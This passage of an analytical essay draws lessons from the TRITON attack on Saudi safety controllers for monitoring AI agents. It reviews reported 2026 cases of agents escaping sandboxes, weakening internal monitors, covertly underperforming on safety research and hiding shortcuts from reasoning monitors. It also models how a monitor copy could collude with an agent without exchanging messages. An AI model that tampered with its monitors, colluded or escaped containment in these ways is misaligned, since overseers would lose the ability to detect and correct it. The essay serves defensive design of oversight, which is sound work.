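In the pressure attack at Natanz, the attackers falsified the readings but did not change the protection program. In 2017, attackers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia targeted the program itself. Their malware, which analysts call TRISIS, TRITON or HatMan, could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis by the security company Dragos, describes it as the first publicly known malware to target a safety instrumented system, the process industries' term for a protection system.

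### Two shutdowns

According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), the attackers were in the company's network by May 2017. On 2 June they accidentally tripped one safety controller, which stopped production. Specialists from Schneider Electric, which makes the Triconex controllers, tested the equipment on site and took the controller back to their laboratory. E&E News reports that they found nothing very unusual. The plant blamed a mechanical fault and restarted after a week.

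On the evening of 4 August the safety system shut the plant down again. The engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. This time investigators searched more widely and found the malware, which had compromised at least six controllers.

Idaho National Laboratory estimates the lost revenue at about $938,000 over ten days, which is less than an hour's sales for a company that sells more than $9 billion a year. Either only part of the complex stopped, as E&E News reports, or the estimate omits much of the lost revenue.

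The US government blames a Russian state research institute for the attack. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment of one of the institute's employees, which alleges that the attackers wanted the plant to run unsafely while appearing normal. SANS, a security training institute, similarly argues that the attackers probably wanted to prevent a safe shutdown rather than cause one, because the ordinary control system offers far more ways to stop a plant. Nobody has established what they planned to do next.

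### Three modules with one program

Each Triconex controller contains three processor modules that run the same logic and vote on the result in every cycle. If one module's outputs differ from those of the other two, the controller treats that module as faulty and takes it out of service.

Suppose a controller should shut down a process when the pressure goes above 40 bar, and the pressure has reached 45. An electrical disturbance has flipped one bit in module B, which turns its limit from 40 into 104. Modules A and C outvote B, and the process stops. But if an attacker loads a program with a limit of 104 into all three modules, they agree to keep running:

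| What has happened | A | B | C | Result at 45 bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fault in B | stop | run | stop | shuts down and removes B |
| Same change in A and B | run | run | stop | keeps running and removes C |
| Same change in all three | run | run | run | keeps running and finds no fault |

When the attacker changes only two modules, the vote removes the one that is still right.

Adding modules doesn't protect against a bad program, or against any other shared cause of failure. If the chance that somebody loads a bad program this year is one in 1,000, it is the same whether the controller has three modules or thirty.

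Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) warns in its guidance that identical processors that check each other are "extremely vulnerable to common mode failure". The warning is about control processors, but the same reasoning applies to safety controllers.

Comparing the modules did help in August, when the controllers started the shutdown after the code in the redundant processors failed a validation check. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware. If the attackers had loaded the same working change into every module, the comparison would have found no difference. An engineer could still have found the change by comparing the program with a clean copy stored elsewhere.

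Three copies of an AI monitor have the same weakness if they load their instructions from one file. If one copy crashes, the other two keep running. But if the agent can add "changes to logging are routine" to the file, all three may approve the missing administrator log, and the record will show a unanimous vote. Using three different models wouldn't help much, since all three would still load the same line.

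A controller can handle faults very well and pass a strict safety review, yet still accept a new program from an intruder. Control Global's *U.S. NRC Certifies Invensys' Triconex Controller Version 10* reports that in 2012 the NRC approved version 10 of the controller for uses that include reactor protection. The Saudi plant ran a version 10 release, though not necessarily the one the NRC reviewed.

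### The key switch

A physical key on the controller's front panel blocks program changes in the run position and allows them in the program position. Somebody at the plant had left the key in the program position while the plant was operating. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), a US government advisory, states that the malware needed both access to the safety network and a key in the program position.

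Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* (2018) calls this a failure to manage changes properly and says the key would very likely have prevented the attack. In Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, Schneider Electric's Andrew Kling also blames the plant, listing the key and the network connection among the customer's missteps. But Schneider made the controller and also left an opening for the attackers. ICS-CERT reports that the malware targeted two flaws in the controller's firmware, which Dragos hadn't known about in 2017.

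Even if no one forgets the key, its protection is limited. Wylie notes in *TRISIS Takeaways* that the key can prevent a first infection but does nothing once attackers have compromised the controller. Turning it back to the run position doesn't remove what they have loaded.

Suppose engineers unlock a controller for one hour a month to make changes. A random event has about a one in 730 chance of falling in that hour. But attackers who stay in the network from early June to early August, as these did, get about two such hours and need only one. FBI guidance recommends an alarm that sounds while the key is in the program position. This would reveal a key left there by mistake, but not an attack during scheduled work, when everybody expects the alarm.

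### Connecting safety and control networks

The position of the key mattered because the attackers could get a program to the controller in the first place. Plants connect their safety and control networks in several ways, and Dragos compares their costs:

| Arrangement | What an intruder on the control network can do | What it costs the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Shared network | attack the safety controllers directly | little, since it saves wiring and support |
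| Read-only firewall | read safety data, but change programs only by getting past the firewall | engineers have to go to the safety workstation to make changes |
| One-way link | receive safety data but send nothing back | no remote changes or requests to the safety system |
| Complete separation | nothing over the network | ordinary control can't use the safety sensors' data |

Attackers can still get in through laptops and USB sticks even when the separation is complete. The firewall seems worthwhile for many plants, because safety programs should change much less often than control programs, so engineers would rarely have to make the trip. However, Dragos also found that safety systems often have more connections than their operators realise, usually because somebody wanted the data for another purpose.

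Process-industry standards allow all these arrangements. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems, calls for separation between the control and safety systems. *Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide from an industry group called The 61508 Association, explains that separation reduces common-cause failures, lets engineers change the control system without having to reassess the safety system, and makes unauthorised changes harder. But Chemical Processing noted in 2018 that the standard allowed both systems on one network and that designs combining them were becoming more common.

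Some of those designs keep the controllers and sensors separate but share one engineering workstation. Sharing it adds little risk from faults, because both controllers keep running if the workstation breaks, but it may be the only shared part an intruder needs. The 61508 Association expects such workstations to have access protection and warns that cyber risk rises with integration.

HSE defines independence as the ability to act without depending on other systems or being influenced by them. In practice, it asks for protection that is "sufficiently independent" and lets designers share components, power supplies or maintenance staff if they explain how they will deal with common causes of failure. It also asks plants to justify any remote diagnostic connection, since somebody could use one to alter a safety setting. The guidance therefore covers influence as well as breakdown, but it gives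 designers a lot of room to decide what counts as "sufficiently" independent.

A check is only as separate as the least protected place from which someone can change it. Suppose a company runs its monitor on a locked server that only two engineers can log into. Every night the server fetches the monitor's instructions from the company's code repository, where the coding agent has permission to edit files. The agent can then change the monitor without logging into the server, so restricting logins doesn't protect the monitor from the agent.

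To find such places, the operator has to trace everything that determines the verdict and what happens afterwards. This includes the model, its instructions, the program that prepares its evidence, the setting for how many objections block an action, and the list of people who receive alerts. It also includes any account that can grant access to one of these.

### A key switch for an AI monitor

An operator could imitate the key switch by setting the monitor's server to reject any new model, instructions or settings until a person approves them on a device that the agent can't use. The server should lock again automatically after each change, because relying on somebody to turn the key back failed in Saudi Arabia.

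A safety controller may run the same program for years, but an operator may rewrite a monitor's instructions every week and replace its model every few months. If the lock is open much of the time for these changes, it gives little protection. The operator could put the strictest lock on the parts that rarely need to change, such as the rule that blocks an action when the monitor gives no verdict, and accept a lighter lock on the instructions.

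It would also make sense to suspend the agent whenever the monitor is unlocked, and to compare the monitor with an approved copy before the agent continues. Otherwise, a patient attacker could wait for the hour each month when the monitor is unlocked. Pausing a coding agent for ten minutes usually isn't very expensive, though stopping a refinery for each change would be.

HSE asks plants to prevent unauthorised modifications, to make sure that authorised ones aren't ill conceived, and to verify afterwards that the safety function still works. The key switch meets only the first requirement, so it doesn't stop a bad change that a person approves. If the agent writes an update to its monitor and an engineer approves it after reading the agent's description, the agent has changed its own monitor even though the key switch worked as intended. Testing the monitor with known bad actions before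 and after the update might reveal the damage.

### Failing safe after a breach

Dragos points out that a breach of a safety system's security isn't in itself a failure of safety. If the system fails safe, it has still done its job. In the August shutdown, for example, the attackers had got into the controllers, but the plant stopped without physical damage.

But this was partly due to the attackers' bugs, and Dragos also warned that the malware could have changed the limits at which the system acts. A controller with its limit set to 104 bar hasn't failed in any way that would make it shut down. Fail-safe design protects against the loss of a controller, but much less against a controller that runs the wrong program without faulting.

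The same is true of monitors. If an agent crashes its monitor, a watchdog timer can suspend the agent's permissions. If it changes the monitor's instructions instead, the monitor goes on resetting the timer and the agent keeps its access.

Protection against an altered monitor has to come from something the same change can't affect. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) recommends physical layers such as pressure relief valves, along with safety logic built from relays, which carries less risk of cyberattack. A simple relief valve opens at its set pressure whatever the controllers do. For an agent that works on a company's files, a rough equivalent is a backup service that keeps every backup for at least 30 days, provided the agent can't reach any account that can change that rule.

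Stopping isn't always enough, either. HSE distinguishes passive protection, such as cutting off power, from active protection, such as emergency cooling, which has to keep working to keep the plant safe. Revoking an agent's permissions is passive. If the agent has already sent a faulty update to customers, the operator also needs a working way to withdraw it that the agent can't disable.

Operators can miss the warning that a safe stop provides. The safety system's shutdown of the process in June was the plant's first warning, but nobody recognised it as an attack, and the attackers kept their access for another two months. Jeffries and colleagues conclude that operators need training to consider a cyberattack when equipment fails for no clear reason.

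Someone operating an AI agent could easily make the same mistake. When a monitor crashes or doesn't match its approved copy, the quickest fix is to reload it and restart the agent. This will usually seem to work, because the crash will usually be an ordinary bug. Saving the stopped monitor first would preserve the evidence, but Schneider Electric's specialists had the controller in their laboratory in June and still missed the attack. Somebody also has to check whether the agent could have caused the failure. Until that check is done, the agent should do only work that needs no monitor.

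## Monitoring at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2026

The attackers in Saudi Arabia had to break into the plant's network before they could reach its safety controllers. An AI agent may not need to break in, because it writes much of what its monitors read and may work on the code that runs them. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google described how they monitor their agents, and outside reviewers examined OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic's claims about risk. The companies' and reviewers' accounts give some direct evidence of how agents and their training can affect a monitor.

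### A penalty on written reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor that reads it may detect a bad plan before the agent carries it out. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google considers this one of its most effective techniques. Monitoring of this kind works only as long as the reasoning reveals what the model is doing, and training can stop it from doing so.

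During training, a grading program scores the model's attempts at tasks, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Some attempts score well because the model took a shortcut, such as making a test pass without fixing the bug, so developers may penalise shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

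The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and the figures suggest that it learned at least partly to write about them less. This didn't require an intention to deceive, since training makes penalised text rarer whatever the reason for the penalty.

A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts would have gone from missing about one in nine to missing more than one in three. An engineer who counted only the shortcuts the model openly discussed would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. Google could tell how many were missed only because it had another way of detecting shortcuts.

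In this case Google's own training changed the evidence, much as a technician might disturb a pressure sensor while repairing the heater. The model didn't tamper with a monitor. The damage affects every monitor that reads the reasoning, so three monitors from rival companies would all lose the same evidence at once. A monitor that reads the edited code would still have evidence to check.

Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, to keep its models' reasoning useful for monitoring, according to a passage that thezvi quotes. It does use the monitors' findings to repair flawed training tasks, which could have a similar but weaker effect. Suppose 100 training tasks allow shortcuts, and the monitor detects the shortcut in 90 of them. Once engineers repair those 90, the model can take shortcuts only in the ten tasks where the monitor misses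 them. The repairs are still worthwhile, but if the same monitor then detects no shortcuts, that is very little evidence that none remain.

Anthropic's training also exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot", thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. This may have made the reasoning less informative, and the Google run is a good reason to check. OpenAI advises developers not to let automated graders see the reasoning at all, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

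Reasoning can become less informative for other reasons too, which makes monitoring results harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Fewer flags could mean fewer bad actions, or monitors that catch a smaller share of them. For example, if Sol takes 100 bad actions and the monitors catch 80%, there are 80 flags. Forty flags for Astra could mean 50 bad actions at the same catch rate, or 100 bad actions at a catch rate of 40%. OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better aligned, so some of the improvement is probably real, but the flag counts alone aren't enough to determine how much.

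### Anthropic's claim of low risk

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had by 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it calls Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment means that a model has aims or tendencies its developer didn't intend.

The argument has eight claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, meaning that it affects a model's behaviour in general. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that the company already knows about or that appears only in certain situations. It considers the safeguards only "somewhat likely" to work against unknown pervasive misalignment.

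The lower confidence makes sense because if a company builds its monitors from the same models as its agents, pervasive misalignment could affect the monitors too. Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which covers Claude models. Claude may find real mistakes in the argument, but its approval adds little assurance against a misalignment it might share.

Some of Anthropic's monitoring happens only after the agent has acted, when an automated system reads the records. Other safeguards, such as isolated environments, code reviews and classifiers that block certain actions, can stop an action beforehand. Anthropic considers reversible and irreversible harm separately, and timing matters much more for irreversible harm. An alert an hour later may be soon enough to restore a deleted file, but it can't bring back a stolen copy of a model. Independence doesn't help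 where no monitor is running, and thezvi lists among Anthropic's disclosures a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

On 20 October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

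An argument from limited capabilities gets weaker with each more capable model. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has serious hidden misalignment, a 10% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 40% chance that the safeguards would fail. The overall risk is

0.02 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.0008, or 0.08%

If a more capable model raises the 10% to 80%, the risk rises eightfold, to 0.64%. But a more capable model may also be better at passing alignment tests and getting past monitors. If the chance of hidden misalignment rises to 5% and the chance that the safeguards fail rises to 60%, the risk is 2.4%, or 30 times the original figure. These numbers are all invented to illustrate how greater capability could be a common cause that weakens several safeguards at once.

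In November METR reviewed another part of the same report, with much more access to Anthropic's data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The low rating for July therefore gives limited reassurance about later models.

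The terms of a review affect how much it can show. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so all their evidence came from the company under review. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted their review, but it did neither, and the conclusions didn't change. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Since 15 October, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

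### OpenAI's containment and monitoring

In July, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then rebuilt much of its containment. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains frontier models with no live internet access. It runs them in sandboxes that limit what they can do, isolates their work further from the underlying computers, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to get out so that engineers can find the gaps first.

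OpenAI also expanded its monitoring to all internal deployments that use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that classifiers check the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a small unit of text, and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

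The internal activity is useful evidence because the agent doesn't compose it the way it composes a report. But if the investigators see only what the classifiers pass on, they can't catch anything the classifiers miss. If the classifiers miss 10% of bad actions and the investigators wrongly dismiss 10% of those they receive, the system catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If both stages examined everything and either could raise an alert, they would catch 99%, provided their misses were independent. That would cost more and produce more false alarms, so OpenAI may have good reasons for its choice.

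OpenAI tested the expanded system on the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but agents in a recording can't react to the monitor, and agents that knew about it might have behaved differently.

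### The central stop

A real case followed in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a gap in its restrictions. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it should have. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, they shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Under a rule OpenAI had set in August, staff were supposed to pause the activity if they couldn't determine within 30 minutes that this kind of alert was false.

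OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job has an identification number, which it must include in every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitor or a researcher has cancelled the job, the engine starts refusing its requests within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving the instruction. If Control Room is unavailable, the engine refuses all requests.

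This follows two of the reactor rules closely. The stop fails into a safe state, and it connects downstream of the research job's code. OpenAI considers that code unsuitable for critical protections because many teams write it and change it often. Agents may write some of it too, so keeping the stop outside that code also limits what they can affect.

Refusing further output may not undo or stop everything the agent has started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process may keep running after Control Room has cut it off from the model. If the agent has already started a program that deletes files, somebody may have to stop that program separately.

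The 35 seconds also exclude the time staff take to decide. If an agent acts every ten seconds and staff take the full 30 minutes to assess an alert, the agent can act about 180 times before they decide and three or four times afterwards. Cutting the technical delay to zero, as OpenAI plans to do, would barely change the total. Pausing the job automatically during the assessment would help far more, although false alarms would then interrupt legitimate research. OpenAI hasn't published figures on false alarms or on how often it has used the stop.

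Every research job that runs agents must also have an approved safety case, an evidence-based argument that the work is safe enough. OpenAI has said it is still working towards safety cases and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A good safety case for a monitor would list every part that the agent can change and show that enough protection remains without those parts. It would need revision whenever the agent gained a new permission.

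### Weakened monitors and the question of collusion

In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring during coding tasks, for reasons it couldn't yet explain (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring during a pilot review in July and August. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). According to OpenAI's November findings, its monitors also mostly missed cases in which GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse work on safety research (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*).

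The October disclosure shows that agents can affect their own monitoring in practice. Two agents did so during ordinary internal work, though the disclosure doesn't establish why. An agent that weakens a monitor through carelessness has the same reach as one that does it to escape notice, so the operator has to put the monitor out of reach either way. But a careless agent is much less likely to look for another way to reach the monitor afterwards.

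Google's evidence on motive is more reassuring. Dragan and Popa report that Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests that Google designed to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. But tests can't cover every temptation an agent will meet in use, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

None of these disclosures shows that a monitor colluded with an agent in deployment. The monitors that missed Astra's poor work may have failed to recognise it, since deliberately poor work can look like an honest failure at a hard task. Language models often make the same mistakes as each other without colluding. But the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that collusion doesn't happen, because collusion and honest mistakes leave the same record.

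Covert underperformance also complicates OpenAI's containment tests, because the company uses its own strongest models as attackers. If the models fail to escape, the barriers may be good, or the models may not have tried their hardest. OpenAI could check by leaving a known gap in a harmless copy of the system and seeing whether the models find and report it. Human testers could provide more evidence, though they may miss gaps that a model would find.

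### The US agencies' ten practices

On 16 October three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and evaluate AI agents. They were the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, which helps to protect civilian networks and infrastructure. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describe the practices in five stages. Several have close counterparts in plant safety and security:

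| Stage | Recommendations that affect monitoring | Plant counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | limit the agent's access, and expect it to find and exploit weaknesses often | the design basis threat |
| Detect | define what the agent may do, and have people and AI systems attack the monitors | mock attacks on a plant's target sets |
| Respond | have a policy for shutting down when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it, and preserve the evidence | protection systems that fail safe |
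| Recover | check monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms before restarting the agent | tests before equipment returns to service |
| Report | share details of incidents and near misses | operating records of common-cause failures |

The agencies depart most from the reactor safety rules by asking operators to plan for an agent that regularly finds defects. Those rules treat a latent defect as something that a plant will rarely trigger.

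Shutting down after tampering is harder than shutting down after an outage, because a watchdog timer won't detect changes to a monitor's instructions. The operator has to compare the monitor with an approved copy and prevent the agent from changing that copy, just as the key switch in Saudi Arabia should have prevented changes to the safety controllers.

The agencies also ask for monitoring tools that the agent can't access and logs that resist tampering, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. Operators should also record the actions that their controls refused. One refused request for a password may be a mistake, but 40 in an hour suggest that the agent is looking for a way in.

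The practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's controls or policies. If an outsider hides an instruction in a web page and the agent follows it, the agencies count that action as instructed, so it isn't a control incident. The distinction is useful for finding the cause but matters less for designing a monitor, because an agent that can switch off its monitor can do so whether the idea was its own or an outsider's.

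In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues that the practices cover monitoring of the model, the software around it, its computer and the network, but leave out the records of the accounts and access tokens that the agent uses. The service that receives a request writes its own log, so a monitor can check the agent's report against a record that the agent didn't write. For example, if a coding agent reports that it only read a customer database, the database's log may show that it also changed 300 entries. This check works only if the agent's account can't edit or delete the log.

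NIST made a similar recommendation on 27 October, in a separate set of principles for managing agents' identities. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the principles call for a record of each agent's actions that the agent can't alter. They also separate decisions about what an agent may do from the agent's decisions about what to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all the principles.

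## Auditors, copies of a model and collusion

The plant criteria assume that a channel has no aims. A pressure sensor has no incentive to hide a high reading, so engineers only have to consider what might break it. An AI monitor, like an insider in nuclear security, may have something to gain, and it can then approve a bad action even when every part of it is working. Auditing has dealt with this problem for longer, because companies often choose and pay their auditors.

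### Auditors chosen by the plants they inspect

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when plants in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, stop choosing and paying their auditors. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. An audit firm visited each plant three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator.

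As safeguards, the rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

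The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants followed new rules and the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
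- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. These false reports were 23 percentage points, or 80%, less common under the new rules.

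The plants also cut their pollution. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules and found that the same firms reported more truthfully at plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. An operator who tests a monitor under one arrangement may likewise learn little about how it will behave under another.

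Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A higher fee without re-checks leaves room for side payments, and re-checks do little if plants can still hire auditors known for leniency. The accuracy bonus seems to have helped separately, but the evidence for that isn't experimental.

Better auditors can't help at plants that aren't audited, and the new rules didn't get more plants to submit audits. In each year, about 30% of plants under the new rules filed no report, similar to the rate under the old rules. Some had closed or said the requirement didn't apply to them.

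### What an honest report has to pay

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper published as a journal article in 1986, is the source of the standard economic model of a corruptible supervisor. Its theme is that coalitions inside an organisation can greatly reduce both supervision and communication.

The model has an owner, a supervisor and an agent, here a worker. The worker knows whether the job is easy or hard, but the owner sees only the output. When the job is easy, the worker wants the owner to think it is hard, so that the worker can put in less effort for the same pay. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job is easy. The supervisor can't forge proof but can hide it, and the worker may offer the supervisor a side payment to hide it.

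Suppose hiding the proof is worth 100 to the worker. Side payments are awkward and risky, so assume that only 60% of what the worker spends reaches the supervisor. The worker will spend at most 100, so the supervisor can get at most 60. The owner can therefore prevent the deal by paying at least that much for the proof:

reward ≥ share that arrives × value of concealment = 0.6 × 100 = 60

The owner pays this only when proof turns up. If that happens on one job in ten, honest reporting costs an average of 6 per job.

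Re-checks reduce the reward needed to stop a supervisor from hiding proof. If a re-check uncovers hidden proof 20% of the time, and the supervisor then loses a licence worth 200, hiding the proof has an expected cost of 40. A reward of 20 is then enough. This may partly explain why the changes in Gujarat worked together.

Extra supervisors can also reduce what the owner has to pay to prevent collusion. Suppose three supervisors hold the same proof and the owner offers one prize for producing it. The worker has to keep all three quiet with the same 100, so at least one of them will get no more than 20. A prize just above 20 will persuade that supervisor to produce the proof.

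Supervisors can also take money for not inspecting at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this to Tirole's model, in which the usual collusion is an agreement to misreport what the supervisor found. The cheap audits in Gujarat appear to be an example of not inspecting. An AI monitor could likewise approve a change without opening the files, so the operator should keep a record of what the monitor read.

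### When the monitor is a copy of the agent

Tirole's supervisor cares only about being paid, not about whether the worker's concealment succeeds. A copy of an AI agent may aim for the result itself, like the colluding monitor in the login-page example, so the agent doesn't have to bribe it.

That makes honesty more expensive. Nothing gets lost in a side payment, so if concealment is worth 100 to the agent, it is also worth 100 to the copy, and the reward for reporting must be at least 100. Adding more copies doesn't help, because the agent has no fixed sum to divide among them. Each copy gets the full benefit of the same outcome. The smallest prize that breaks the deal is:

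| Supervisors who hold the proof | Supervisors who want a share of 100 | Copies that share the agent's aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100 |
| 3 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 6 | 100 |

The copies may not need to exchange messages to collude. Suppose the agent gains 10 if a bad action goes through and loses 90 if the monitor reports it. The agent then benefits on average only if the chance of approval is above 90%. An agent that knows nothing about its monitor might put that chance at 50% and hold back. If the monitor is a copy, the agent can consider what it would do in the monitor's place, conclude that approval is 95% likely, and go ahead. The copy reasons the same way and approves, so a search of their messages would find no sign of a plan.

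This works only if the two copies have the same goal, and having the same weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model) doesn't guarantee that. The agent and the monitor get different instructions and different evidence, and language models respond strongly to both. Even copies with the same kind of goal can have separate interests. If each aims for a high score on its own task, the monitor might readily report the agent. The danger is greater if the copies share a goal outside their own tasks, such as keeping the model's successors from being retrained, because one copy's success then serves the other.

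The operator also doesn't need to be sure that the monitor will report. In the example, lowering the agent's estimate of the chance of approval from 95% to 85% is enough to make the bad action not worth the risk, but this depends on how much the agent has to lose. If it loses only 10 when reported, it will go ahead whenever approval is more likely than not.

### Drexler's argument about many different systems

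Using many different AI systems may avoid the problems with using copies of one model. Eric Drexler argued this in a 2022 essay, objecting that many researchers equate AI safety with controlling a single superintelligent system, one far more capable than people. The argument goes back to a section of *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) reprints that section with new comments.

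In Drexler's design, some AI systems propose plans and others look for faults in them. People choose among the plans, and specialised systems carry out the steps while others check the results. Any of these systems might be untrustworthy. But to deceive the people in charge, the proposers need every critic to go along, and a single critic that points out the deception can ruin it. Drexler lists conditions that make this kind of collusion easier or harder:

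| Easier | Harder |
|---|---|
| few systems have to take part | many systems have to take part |
| it succeeds even if some refuse | it fails if any refuse |
| the systems have similar histories and aims | their histories differ and their aims may conflict |
| any two can communicate freely | information flows through a few limited channels |
| they meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | each makes a single decision and sees little |
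| they all know these facts about their situation | they lack that shared knowledge |

Designers often have ordinary reasons to prefer conditions that make collusion harder. Varied critics find more mistakes, and a fixed model that starts each problem with no memory of the last gives more consistent results.

Using more critics can make it much less likely that all of them collude, if they decide separately. If each of ten critics would join a deception with probability 80%, all ten would join only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If the ten are copies that always decide alike, all ten would join 80% of the time.

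Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, which would be enough to show that collusion isn't inevitable. A design that fails doesn't refute this claim. The argument also doesn't depend on keeping the systems weak, as Drexler points out when replying to a critic in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*.

Other critics think that very capable systems would notice that they do better by cooperating with each other than by informing on each other, however cleverly people arranged things. They wouldn't need to share an aim. Suppose two systems want different futures, and each values its own at 100 and anything else at zero. If they cooperate against their operators and then toss a coin for the outcome, each expects 50. If one informs and the operators shut both down, each gets zero. On this view, operators could rely only on systems with almost exactly opposite aims to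 betray each other. Limiting communication might not help much either, since systems this capable might predict each other's choices by working through each other's reasoning.

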